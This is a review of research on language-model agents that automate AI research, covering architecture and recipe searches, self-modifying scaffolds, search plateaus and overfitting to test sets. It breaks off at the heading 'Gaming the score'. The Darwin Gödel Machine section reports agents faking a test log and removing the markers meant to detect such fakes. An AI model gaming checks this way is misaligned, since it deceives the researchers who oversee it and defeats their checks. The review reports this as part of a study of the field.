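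Another design question is which earlier candidate to develop next. In *EvoTreeNAD*, Yu, Jiu and colleagues (2026) start with no network and keep a family tree of every design their agents produce. They judge each branch by the average of its best few descendants. Suppose one branch has ten designs that all score 0.5, while another has two that score 0.9 and 0.8 and eight that score 0.3. The first has the higher overall average (0.50 compared with 0.41), but the best fifth of the second averages 0.85, so the search continues there.

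In a controlled comparison on CIFAR-10, this rule beat three alternatives: asking the language model for designs directly, always continuing from the best design in the latest batch, and judging a branch by its overall average. The final networks had an error rate of 2.05%. DARTS reached 2.76% in 2018, but it used a different training procedure, so the search may not account for the whole gap.

### Searches over training recipes

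In Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, an agent edits a 630-line training program and tests each change in a short training session. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, its training time fell by 11%, an average of about 0.6% per change.

The result is encouraging because the gains held when the model's size changed, although both models were small. Another user, Tobias Lütke, who heads the e-commerce company Shopify, wrote that 37 experiments run overnight produced a 19% improvement in a model trained on company data. Pepe and colleagues report that an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 lowered the validation loss on the original task to 0.968 bits per byte of text within the fixed time limit, beating the best published figure.

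Such gains don't show that a language model is the best tool for running the search. Many recipe changes only adjust hyperparameters, which are numbers such as the learning rate, and researchers have long had algorithms for choosing them. Two of these algorithms, TPE and CMA-ES, use no knowledge of neural networks. TPE divides past runs into good and bad ones and proposes settings that are common among the good and rare among the bad. CMA-ES draws settings from a probability distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the settings that scored best.

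Ferreira and colleagues compared language models with classical optimizers in March 2026. Chi and colleagues, summarizing the evidence on autoresearch, write that the agents' edits behave like hyperparameter search and perform worse than both CMA-ES and TPE. On this evidence, training on thousands of papers gives a model little advantage in choosing hyperparameter values. However, a classical optimizer can't rewrite the program, and someone has to choose which settings it may vary.

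*AI4AI-Bench* tests whether agents go beyond tuning. Chi and colleagues chose ten research projects, each with its own learning method, such as training on human preferences or removing weights from a trained model with little loss of performance. An agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the method's code and can run a quick proxy test as often as it likes. The edited code then runs from scratch for up to 12 hours, and a hidden test scores the resulting model.

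On the common scale, 0.1 means that the model is as good as the original code would have produced, and 1 means a perfect result. For improvements the formula is

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (share of the distance to perfection that the agent closed)

In the weight-removal task, for example, the original method leaves a model with a perplexity of 53.4, which corresponds to a loss of 3.98. Lowering the perplexity to 16.2 reduces the loss to 2.79, which is 30% closer to zero and earns a score of 0.37.

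Chi and colleagues tested six systems in 29 configurations. The average score was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 43% of the attempts, the resulting model was worse than the one the original code would have produced. A perfect score would require a loss of zero, which no language model can reach on real text, so a low score doesn't mean that an agent missed easy gains. But the agents could have avoided the worse-than-original results by leaving the code alone, which would have scored about 0.1.

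Most agents never changed how the model learns. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 only adjusted settings such as hyperparameters, training length or model size. These scored 0.126 on average, while the 122 that changed the learning method or its data averaged 0.226. When the systems had more time to reason, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Longer reasoning may also have improved the changes themselves, so the choice of what to change may not explain the whole difference.

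### Rewriting the program around a fixed model

Some of the largest reported gains come from searches that improve a language model's scaffold, the code around it, without changing the model's weights. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent made up of a language model and a Python program that lets it read, edit and run files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and has it modify its own Python program. The system then tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive. These tests replace the proof of improvement that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires.

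The share of problems the agent solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agent gained better editing tools, a step that produces several solutions and ranks them, and a record of earlier failures. Switching off either the self-modification or the archive made the search do worse. Some ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only the best agent so far would have discarded them.

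A scaffold that the search developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also helped o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is good evidence that the search found generally useful tools and routines. It also shows that the gains came from the scaffold, so the search didn't produce a successor to the underlying model. Sakana AI leaves improving that model's training to future work.

The agents sometimes cheated as well. One faked a log of its code passing tests that it had never run. When the researchers rewarded agents for not inventing such results, some removed the markers the researchers used to detect the problem. The researchers noticed because the archive records every change.

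The Darwin Gödel Machine also had a fixed part, a procedure written by people that examined each agent's results and gave it instructions on what to improve. The design relied on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at modifying itself. That is reasonable, but an agent that gets better at reviewing papers won't necessarily write better code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore put the part that solves tasks and the part that makes improvements into one program, and let the agent edit both.

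The new system gained about as much as the old one on programming, but did much better on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. The agents added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance, which both help with later improvements. Zhang and colleagues then moved agents that had developed on those two tasks to a third, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The agents were still good at producing better agents, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes improvements.

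This comes closer to Yudkowsky's idea of reinvested gains than the other searches here, because the system gets better at improving itself. However, the language model and the tests stay the same throughout, and in the main experiments so does the rule that chooses which agents to develop. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

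### Has any search produced a better leading model?

None of these results made a leading model more capable. AlphaEvolve's kernel was used to train one, but it only cut training time by 1%. The architecture searches tested models with at most 3 billion weights, autoresearch improved small models, and the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents changed only scaffolds. Companies may have used similar discoveries in leading models without publishing them.

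Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes A-Evolve-Training, a system that tried different training techniques on a larger language model, with 30 billion weights, and used the results of each round to plan the next. Over four rounds, the model's benchmark scores improved only modestly. This search changed the model's weights, so it comes closer to building a successor than a scaffold search does, but it started from an existing model.

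Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AIs generating better and better AIs by themselves is nonsense. He argues that a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself thoroughly in the real world. AlphaEvolve has made small contributions to both training and hardware, so automated search can help with both. But people chose those problems, wrote the scoring functions and decided which results to use.

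Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to adopt this kind of search. In his plan, many agents tune small models, the most promising ideas are tried on larger and larger models, and human help is optional. He admits that the code for training a leading model is far larger and more complex than his 630 lines, but considers the remaining work "just engineering". The plan depends on the ideas that look most promising on small models also working on larger ones.

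## Why do long searches stop improving?

Karpathy's plan also depends on agents finding improvements for as long as the search runs. But long searches often reach a plateau, where many experiments pass without raising the best score.

Some slowing is unavoidable. A program that draws designs at random and learns nothing from them will find improvements less and less often. Its second design has a one in two chance of being the best so far, and its hundredth has a one in a hundred chance. On average, it sets about five records in its first 100 draws and only 0.7 in the next 100. A search can therefore plateau even if nothing has gone wrong, because better designs may be rare or there may be none left to find.

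### How a greedy search gets stuck

The simplest searches keep a change only if it immediately improves the score. Computer scientists call this hill climbing. Someone who only walks uphill ends up on the nearest hilltop, even if a higher one is across the valley. Similarly, the search stops at a local optimum, a design that no single allowed change improves.

In an invented example, a search tests two changes to a model with a validation loss of 3.00. Doubling the learning rate makes training unstable. Adding normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a steady range, slows training, so the model gets through less text in the time allowed. But the layers also keep training stable at the higher learning rate.

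| Learning rate | Normalization layers | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| normal | no | 3.00 |
| doubled | no | 3.08 |
| normal | yes | 3.02 |
| doubled | yes | 2.91 |

A greedy search tests each change separately and rejects both, so it never tests the pair that gives 2.91. Testing every pair would find it, but 100 possible changes make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

A search can get past worse intermediate designs if it sometimes accepts one. Simulated annealing accepts a design that raises the loss by d with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a setting that shrinks over time. With T = 0.02, it would accept the normalization layers, which raise the loss by about 0.02, 37% of the time. Once they are in place, doubling the learning rate is an improvement. A search can also keep an archive of older designs and return to them, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

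Whether a design is a local optimum depends on which changes the search can make in one step. If the search could make both changes in one edit, the starting design in the example would no longer be a local optimum. A language model may well propose two changes that belong together, so a search that uses one should get stuck less easily than a search that uses random variation.

### One agent over ten weeks

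*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) follows a greedy search of this kind over about ten weeks. One language-model agent started with a weak image classifier and proposed, coded and interpreted about 100 experiments, one at a time. It kept each change that improved accuracy and reverted the rest. The search used about 2,400 GPU-hours, and a typical experiment ran for two and a half hours.

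An image network holds many grids of numbers, called channels, which respond to different patterns. A transformer for images normally uses attention to compare places in the picture, but in this task attention could only compare channels. Safdar and Saadeldin chose this restriction so that the agent couldn't rely on a familiar method.

Their log of experiments gives the following totals. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes of images.

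| Stage | Experiments | Changes kept | Total gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first ideas | 6 | 4 | 22.85 |
| CIFAR-10, mostly training settings | 7 | 5 | 1.59 |
| CIFAR-10, plateau | 29 | 6 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, after access to research papers | 21 | 8 | 1.49 |
| CIFAR-100, larger network | 31 | 10 | 2.03 |
| ImageNet | 18 | 2 | 0.26 |

The first experiment raised accuracy from 69.67% to 91.08%, about 80% of the agent's total gain on CIFAR-10. It added the feed-forward layers that ordinary transformers already have, so this gain reflects a weak starting design more than a clever search. The network also grew from 1.7 million weights to about 6 million during the first three stages.

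During the plateau, the agent kept proposing sensible adjustments to the settings, but few of them helped. It never detected that such adjustments were no longer producing much improvement. Progress resumed when Safdar and Saadeldin gave it access to research papers and code repositories. The share of experiments that changed the network's code, rather than only its settings, rose from 5% to 76%. The average gain per experiment doubled, from 0.034 points to 0.071.

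It is unclear how much of the recovery came from the papers, because Safdar and Saadeldin also permitted code-level changes at the same time and told the agent to base its ideas on published results. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effects. Training an extra classifier partway through the network accounted for 0.60 of the 1.49 points, and replacing the feed-forward layers' activation with SwiGLU accounted for another 0.12. Many of the smaller gains may be noise, since ten of the 14 changes kept in the plateau and the recovery were worth 0.13 points or less, the average change that Yang and colleagues found from using a new random seed.

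Several lessons from the small network were wrong for the larger one.

| Setting | Smaller network, CIFAR-10 | Larger network, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Blending pairs of training images | turning it off gained 0.68 | turning it on gained 0.77 |
| Training towards slightly less than full confidence | turning it off gained 0.13 | turning it on gained 0.30 |
| Skipping random layers during training | turning it off gained 0.46 | turning it off lost 0.60 |

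The agent carried the old settings over without comment and retested them only after a person told it to. The images and parts of the test procedure changed along with the network, so the network's size may not be the only cause.

On ImageNet the agent had papers, permission to edit code, an instruction to propose bold ideas and a list of five directions to consider. It still found only two improvements in 18 experiments. After the second, it tried five narrow variations on the same component, and all failed. During this period it wrote in its notes that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next experiment was usually another small variation. When it finally tried a different operator, accuracy fell by half a point.

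Safdar and Saadeldin mostly blame the rule they had imposed. It stopped their agent from developing two designs side by side or combining two ideas that had each failed alone, so any agent would have seemed to avoid bold changes. They also partly blame the model, because it went back to small changes whenever a bold one failed and kept returning to the same well-known papers. They didn't test the same agent under a different rule. The evidence comes from a single run, and a second run might have had a different first idea, a shorter plateau or no plateau.

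### Repeating the same search

When a search stops improving, running it again from the start can show whether the agent could have scored higher. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) started the same agent eight times on a programming contest problem. The best score in each run ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and the gaps remained after a lot more computation. On another contest problem, the runs ended with scores from 7.8 to 59.8.

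To see what the agents were doing when progress stalled, Cai and colleagues mapped the programs by similarity. A language model described how each program worked, then judged which of two programs was more similar to a third. An algorithm placed the programs on a flat map to fit about 6,000 of these judgments for each problem. The maps agreed with 85% of the judgments not used to make them, compared with 50% for guessing. Most runs stayed within one region of the map, which Cai and colleagues call an idea basin. However, the judgments all came from one language model, and on a scheduling problem the regions overlapped so much that the researchers drew no conclusions from them.

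Their remedy uses two operations. Forking makes several copies of the agent that work separately from the same files, and flushing clears the conversation, so that a copy inherits the program but not the reasoning that led to it. The full schedule is:

1. Four agents start from nothing, and each uses about 6% of the budget.
2. The agent with the best score continues alone until the search has used 33% of the budget.
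3. Four copies start from its files with an empty conversation, and each again gets about 6%.
4. The best copy continues alone, and the procedure repeats at 66%.

Cai and colleagues compared fork-and-flush with one long run and with the best of four independent runs, each with a quarter of the budget. They rescaled the scores so that 0 was the worst result on a task and 1 the best. Across 13 tasks, the average was 0.47 for one long run, 0.54 for the best of four and 0.78 for fork-and-flush. On 11 of the tasks, they also tried each operation alone. Flushing raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55, forking to 0.57, and both together to 0.71.

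Rescaling makes small and large gains look alike. On one task the average score rose only from 72.59 to 72.81, while on another it more than doubled, from 23.7 to 57.5. On a codebreaking task, fork-and-flush did worse than a single long run. The budgets were equal only in the language model's tokens and excluded the agents' own programs and training jobs, which took up most of the time.

That matters for AI research, where training is usually the expensive part, and few of the 13 tasks concern machine learning. One is to write faster code for a simulated chip, and another is to find a data layout that saves a language model repeated work. Only one involves training a model, a small image classifier that has to be both accurate and compact. On that task, the average score was 0.429 for one long run, 0.560 for the best of four runs and 0.572 for fork-and-flush. Nearly all of the gain came from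 starting several times, and the further 0.012 from fork-and-flush is far smaller than the differences between runs.

Another result from Cai and colleagues fits Safdar and Saadeldin's observations. In the later rounds, they told two of the four copies to pick a fundamentally different approach. Those copies won 81 of 178 rounds, slightly less than half, so the instruction made no measurable difference. In one run on a packing problem, three copies stayed where they were, while the fourth moved to a new region of the map with its first submission. That run finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for ordinary runs.

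Stronger models may not solve the problem. Cai and colleagues gave three open models logic puzzles with between 10 and 100,000 variables. Repeated runs agreed when a puzzle was very easy or hopelessly hard, and differed most when the model performed about halfway between random guessing and a good conventional solver. If research always takes place at the edge of what a model can do, its results will keep depending on where a run happens to start.

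### Changing the strategy during the search

Fork-and-flush intervenes on a fixed schedule. EvoX, a system that evolves programs in the style of AlphaEvolve, rewrites its own search strategy when progress stalls. The strategy determines which earlier program the language model should change, which others it sees as examples, and whether it should make a small adjustment or redesign the program. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, rate each strategy by the progress it brings over a window of W attempts:

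value = (s_end − s_start) × log(1 + s_start) / √W

Here s_start and s_end are the best scores at the beginning and end of the window. The logarithm weights late progress more heavily, since it is usually harder. A gain of 0.05 from a score of 0.6 counts 1.8 times as much as the same gain from 0.3. If the gain in a window is too small, a language model reads the record of past strategies and writes a new strategy.

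One task was to write a filter that removes noise from a changing signal without delaying it. A fixed strategy that picked earlier programs at random improved the score from 0.499 to 0.530 and then stalled, because it kept adjusting simple moving averages. EvoX began in the same way. After 20 attempts it switched to refining the best program so far, which didn't help because that program was also a moving average. After 40, it began to pair programs with opposite strengths, such as a smooth but slow filter with a fast one, and the score rose by 0.119. Switching to bolder redesigns added 0.056, and fine adjustments at the end added 0.022. The final score was 34% higher than the fixed strategy's.

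So the language model could write better solutions than those it had reached at the first plateau. EvoX also beat other evolutionary systems on most of nearly 200 tasks from mathematics, computer systems and programming contests. But Liu and colleagues report that some runs settled early into strong local optima and did not escape. None of these tasks involved designing and training a new model.

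The advantage of evolutionary search may also be smaller than it looks. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares EvoX and two similar systems with plain repetition, in which a language model writes a fresh program each time without seeing earlier ones. One evolutionary attempt uses about six times as many tokens as a fresh one, because the prompt includes earlier programs. When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, it was ahead by 23% to 28%.

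These margins are probably a little low, because evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, while repetition had nearly stopped improving. On four of the five tasks, the choice among the three strategies made little difference. But on the geometry problem, editing a good program kept producing improvements, so the benefit of a careful search depends heavily on the task.

### A hundred ten-minute experiments

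*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) moves the comparison to language models. It takes the small training program from autoresearch and sets nine goals, such as the fewest weights, the least memory or the shortest training time. A design counts only if its prediction error stays below 1.05 bits per byte of text, which is slightly worse than the original program's error. Each search may run up to 100 experiments, each with ten minutes of training.

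The simplest agent search worked on one program, tested one modification at a time and kept each one that improved the program. It came second overall with both language models tested, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, ahead of most of the systems that used teams of agents, archives or evolving populations. A version that kept up to four programs at once did worse with both models.

This complicates the case against greedy search. With only 100 experiments, a search that spreads them over several designs can't develop any of them far, and a greedy search may use up its budget before a local optimum holds it back. The simple search also read the full history of failures before each proposal. Some competing systems used little of their budgets. With GPT-6 Astra, one averaged 15 experiments and another 30.

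TPE, the hyperparameter optimizer that had outperformed agents on autoresearch, did worst. In the search for the smallest model, it soon stopped improving at 26 million weights, while most of the agent searches with Claude Opus 5 got below 16 million. TPE could only choose settings, and no setting allowed it to reuse one layer in place of eight separate ones. Some of the agents did this, and gave each reuse its own adjustable strength. Chen and colleagues note that researchers had recently published something very similar, which the agents may or may not have known about.

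Chen and colleagues also varied the conditions of the search:

- **Constraints.** When they relaxed the error limit from 1.05 to 2.0, the simple search cut the model from 18.9 million weights to 0.7 million. Much of this is just the price of quality, because a worse model can be smaller. But a slightly loose limit also lets a search keep a structural change that costs some accuracy at first.
- **Budget.** With 20 GPU-hours in total, 60 short experiments found a smaller model than fewer, longer ones did. The longer experiments found models that predicted text better.
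- **History.** A search for less computation per token started from a program that an earlier search had made small. It cut the computation by another 34% without adding any weights. A search for faster training from the same program succeeded too, but made the model 25% larger.

The last result suggests an easy way to get past a plateau. When no small change improves a design on one measure, small changes can usually still improve it on another, and those changes may make further progress on the first measure possible. Chen and colleagues tried something related by giving an agent a library of discoveries from all nine goals and asking it for a better model. After an hour of training, the agent's design had an error of 0.911 bits per byte, compared with 0.930 for the original program at the same size. They didn't run an equally long search without the library, so it is unclear how much the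 library contributed.

### Bad procedures or missing ideas?

All these searches had a score to improve. Much research begins with a question that has no score, and agents have done worse at that kind of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original authors graded the results and rejected both. The recurring failures that Kirgis and colleagues list include uncreative responses and poor judgment of what is good enough to publish.

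This looks like a shortage of ideas. If so, better search procedures will only bring agents to the same plateau sooner. Safdar and Saadeldin's ImageNet results support this reading, as does the small share of original ideas among ASI-Arch's successful designs. But two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders had already worked out their own answers, which may have made them hard to please. The procedure was also at fault. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, the agents ignored explicit rules about how much time to spend on exploration.

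The best evidence for the other reading, that people can repair the procedures, is the spread between identical runs. If one run stalls at 68 and another run of the same model reaches 100, the first didn't stall because the model lacked the necessary ideas. This argument only applies to scores up to that of the best run. Fork-and-flush scored well above the best ordinary run on two tasks. It reached 67 on a problem of ordering 1,000 items, where the best ordinary run in the comparison reached 30, and 106 on the contest problem where no ordinary run had passed 60. On most of the other tasks, its best run was slightly better or slightly worse than the best ordinary run.

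The search procedure causes many of the plateaus in optimization problems with an exact score. The evidence on designing and training models is much more limited. It consists of one case study that has not been repeated, one small image classifier on which fork-and-flush barely beat starting over, and a benchmark in which a greedy search did well.

A direct test would run several procedures many times with the same language model, on a task that involves training models, and would count the compute used for training as well as tokens. If some procedures regularly improved past the point where others stalled, the procedures that stalled were the problem. If they all stalled at about the same level, researchers could test whether the searches lacked an idea. They could choose a discovery published after the language model's training data ends, wait for every search to reach its plateau, and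 then add one sentence describing the discovery. A sudden improvement would mean that the searches had lacked the idea and were able to use it. If the searches didn't improve, that idea wasn't the obstacle, and the design might already be close to the best that the task allows. Safdar and Saadeldin came close to this experiment when they gave their agent the research papers, but they changed its instructions at the same time.

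## When does a measured gain fail to hold up?

An explanation of why a design works gives researchers a second way to check a result. If the explanation predicts that a change will speed up training and the new model doesn't train faster, either the explanation or the measurement is wrong. Without an explanation, researchers have only the measurements. The search can stall, or it can keep producing apparent improvements that are due to luck, hold only in small models, exploit a flaw in the scoring, or damage something nobody measured.

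### Lucky winners

Suppose an agent tests 700 changes to a training recipe, as many as Karpathy's autoresearch did, and none of them has any effect. The scores still differ, because every run starts from different random weights. If this noise follows a normal distribution, the best of the 700 will look about 3.1 standard deviations better than the original recipe. A single useless change would score that well only about once in a thousand trials, so anyone who saw only the winner would find it convincing. About 35 of the 700 would pass a 5% significance test, which a useless change passes one time in 20.

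If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.005, roughly the spread between Shazeer's repeated runs, the winner would seem to lower the loss by 0.016, nearly a third of SwiGLU's gain in his short runs.

A greedy search would keep about six of the 700, and its best score would then include about three standard deviations of luck. A real improvement worth one standard deviation would beat that score only about 2% of the time, so a lucky score can cause a plateau.

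The simplest remedy is to test the accepted changes again. If the agent retests all 35 with new random seeds, about two will pass again, and a third round will probably eliminate those. Averaging four runs of each change also halves the noise. Another option is to require a larger gain when there are more tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which for 700 changes requires a gain of about 3.8 standard deviations. This saves computation but rejects many small but real gains. Karpathy tested his 20 changes again by applying them together to a larger model, and the improvement held.

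Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 published changes to the transformer and corrected for multiple comparisons. For each change, they trained a model with 1.2 billion weights and measured its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Three runs of the unmodified model had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. Six changes beat the unmodified model's average by more than two standard deviations, but only two gains remained significant after the correction. With 19 tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. But chance alone would produce only about one false positive, so several of the six gains are probably real. Three runs are too few to estimate the noise precisely.

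### Using the same test again and again

Rerunning with new random seeds can't correct for luck in the choice of test questions, because every run uses the same questions. The problem gets worse when a search uses earlier scores to choose what to try next.

If 700 lists of random answers are scored on a test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions, the best list will score about 51.6%. Answering each question by majority vote among the 350 or so lists that scored above 50% will raise the score to about 56% on this test, but the score on any other test will still be only 50%. Each list's score gives a little information about the correct answers, and the vote combines it.

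In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed a theory of how reusing a test set makes its scores less reliable. If someone chooses all k candidates in advance, the largest error in their scores on n questions grows roughly as √(log k / n). If each candidate can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow as √(k/n). Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates multiplies the first quantity by about 1.4 and the second by 10. Their remedy adds random noise and reveals the held-out score only when it clearly differs from the score on the training data. The same test set can then reliably score many more candidates.

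Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a simpler rule, called the Ladder, for competition leaderboards. It reports a new score only if an entry beats the previous best by a fixed step, and otherwise repeats that best score. With a step of one percentage point, the 700 random lists would probably change the reported score from 50% only once, so someone who wanted to combine them would learn almost nothing about which lists to keep.

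In practice, this kind of overfitting is much milder than the worst case. According to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), studies that built new test sets found that improvements on old benchmarks largely carried over, even when the benchmarks had been reused for years. The paper attributes this to compression. A model recipe that can be described in a few words can't contain much information about the quirks of a particular test set. In the paper's experiments, research agents that learned only whether each model had beaten the record still made progress that held up on fresh data.

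The protection failed when agents could read the validation data and were told to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never seen. So the operators of a search should hide the test data from the agent, reveal as little as possible about the scores, and keep a second test set for the final candidates.

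### Changes that help only where someone found them

Even a real gain may depend on the code or model size that produced it. Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 transformer variants in one codebase and trained them with the same settings. Most did not meaningfully improve on the standard model, which had 223 million weights.

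| Variant | Loss after 65,536 steps | Loss after 524,288 steps | Language understanding | Summarization | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.182 | 1.838 | 71.66 | 17.78 | 26.62 |
| SwiGLU | 2.127 | 1.789 | 76.00 | 18.20 | 27.02 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 2.227 | 1.821 | 76.77 | 17.62 | 26.82 |
| Transparent attention | 2.181 | 1.874 | 54.31 | 10.40 | 26.80 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.220 | 1.863 | 73.67 | 10.76 | 26.58 |

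Higher scores are better in the last three columns. The Evolved Transformer, which an automated search produced, ended with a higher loss than the standard model and was no better at English-to-German translation, the task used in that search. A mixture of softmaxes, which combines several predictions of the next token, trains more than a third more slowly than the standard model. It did worse than the standard model after the short run but better after the long one, so a search that relied on short runs would have discarded it.

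Most of the variants that did help were small changes, added weights or computation, or were invented in the same codebase. SwiGLU was a small change that was invented in the same codebase, but many other developers have since adopted it successfully.

Mistakes in rebuilding the variants could explain some of the failures. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it. Poor settings are a more serious possibility, because the researchers deliberately didn't tune each variant. They did try 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer, and its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the standard model's 2.182.

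Zhao and colleagues tested a newer group of changes at two model sizes. HybridNorm, one of the two changes that had passed the strict test at 1.2 billion weights, failed at 3 billion. Its training collapsed in all three runs, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. HybridNorm places some of its normalization after a layer instead of before it, and researchers had known since 2020 that this can make training unstable in deep networks. This known risk would have been a reason for caution, but it did not show up in the score at the smaller size.

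Seven other promising changes, including squared ReLU, which an earlier automated search had found, beat the standard model at both sizes. But the seventh-best design at the smaller size came first at the larger one, and the previous winner fell to sixth. Most of the designs were run only once, so this change in order could be noise. All seven comparisons at 3 billion weights also rely on a single run of the standard model. Even the smallest gain, though, was more than four times the standard deviation at the smaller size, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their order.

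### Optimizers that lose their lead

Some design changes, such as the transformer, become more valuable with scale. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that newer optimizers become less valuable with scale. Inventors had claimed that their optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but many had compared them with an AdamW recipe whose learning rate was badly chosen. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast.

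After careful tuning, none of the alternative optimizers was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. As models grew from 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion weights, the speed of the best ones, including Muon, fell to 1.1 times AdamW's. A fitted curve predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. Rankings also changed during training, because lowering the learning rate towards the end helped some optimizers more than others.

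In one study, Lion, an optimizer found by automated search on small tasks, stayed close to AdamW but fell further behind as models grew. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found that Lion scaled poorly, in tests on models with 720 million weights. Both studies used models smaller than today's leading ones, but their results give little reason to expect Lion's early advantage to hold at that scale.

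The two studies disagree about which optimizer is best. Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat another optimizer, MARS, while the other benchmark found the reverse. Wen and colleagues think this is mostly because the other team used less text in each training step. The shrinking lead may also depend on the settings. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports steady gains for optimizers of Muon's type when researchers adjust the settings properly for each model size.

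### Can small experiments be made reliable?

Lourie, Cho and colleagues argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that results from small models are misleading mainly because researchers don't tune the models enough. When they drew settings at random, 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss for a model with 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% for one with 134 million. With four random draws, a researcher has a 28% chance of finding at least one setting that good for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. If two small designs are poorly tuned, a measured difference between them may come more from luck with settings than from the designs.

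Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law in their smallest models after trying four settings at each size. With 64 settings the law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate enough to predict the loss of a model several times larger. They also tested the method on an old dispute about whether a transformer should normalize its numbers before or after each layer. Researchers had needed nearly three years and a theoretical analysis to settle on "before", and the small experiments led to the same answer.

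This conclusion still required judgment. The curves Lourie and colleagues fitted predicted that normalizing afterwards would eventually win if the two designs could have different minimum losses, but that normalizing first would stay ahead if they shared the same minimum. Small errors in the data have a large effect on predictions far beyond the sizes they measured, so the researchers rely more on the comparison near those sizes and on how hard each design was to tune.

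Their method applies only when the training data stay the same, and choices about data made with small models can also fail to hold for larger ones. According to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), rankings of data recipes from small models trained at normal learning rates agreed only moderately with rankings from large models, with a rank correlation below 0.75. Much lower learning rates raised it above 0.92. But in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), the better choice reversed as the model grew. Repeating a collection of text 36 times was better than 24 times for a model with 35 million weights, but clearly worse for one with 80 million.

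Small experiments can't show how far their results carry over. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites developers who correctly predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from runs that used a thousandth of the compute, but who could confirm the prediction only by training the large model. For automated searches, Safdar and Saadeldin recommend recording the conditions in which each finding held and retesting the most important findings whenever those conditions change.

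### An agent trained to predict the change

If the best settings shift with scale in a regular way, an agent might learn the pattern. In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to choose settings for expensive experiments from the results of cheaper ones. They first built a lookup table of results from more than a million GPU-hours of experiments. The agent can practise by proposing a configuration and looking up its result within seconds, instead of training a model each time.

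The table covers four kinds of choice: a network's dimensions, pretraining settings such as the learning rate, settings for reinforcement learning, and the mixture of training data. In each practice problem, the agent sees the best configurations from smaller experiments and then has up to five attempts at a larger one. It learns in two stages, first by imitating successful attempts and then by reinforcement learning that rewards good choices throughout its attempts. The final test uses larger experiments than any in its practice. Guo and colleagues report the results as regret:

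regret = (best known result − agent's best result) / (best known result − worst result)

A regret of 0 means the agent found the best known configuration. Training reduced average regret from 0.247 to 0.035. Reusing the best settings from smaller experiments did worse than the trained agent, which is further evidence that the best settings change with scale.

A good choice doesn't show that the agent's written reasoning is sound. In one example, the best learning rate was 0.00195 for a model with 268 million weights and 0.00069 for one with 429 million. For a model with 536 million weights and more training text, the agent wrote that the rate should lie between those values, adjusted slightly upward, and chose 0.00195. Its result was 0.67% better than the untrained agent's. Yet the trend in model size alone suggests a rate below 0.00069, and the agent gave no calculation to show that the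 extra text justified a rate nearly three times as high.

The agent has learned an empirical pattern, which may fail outside the range of its data. The largest experiments in the table used models with 7 billion weights or 20 billion training tokens. The table contains only configurations that people had already tested, so these results don't show whether the agent could predict how a new kind of layer would scale.

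### Gaming the score

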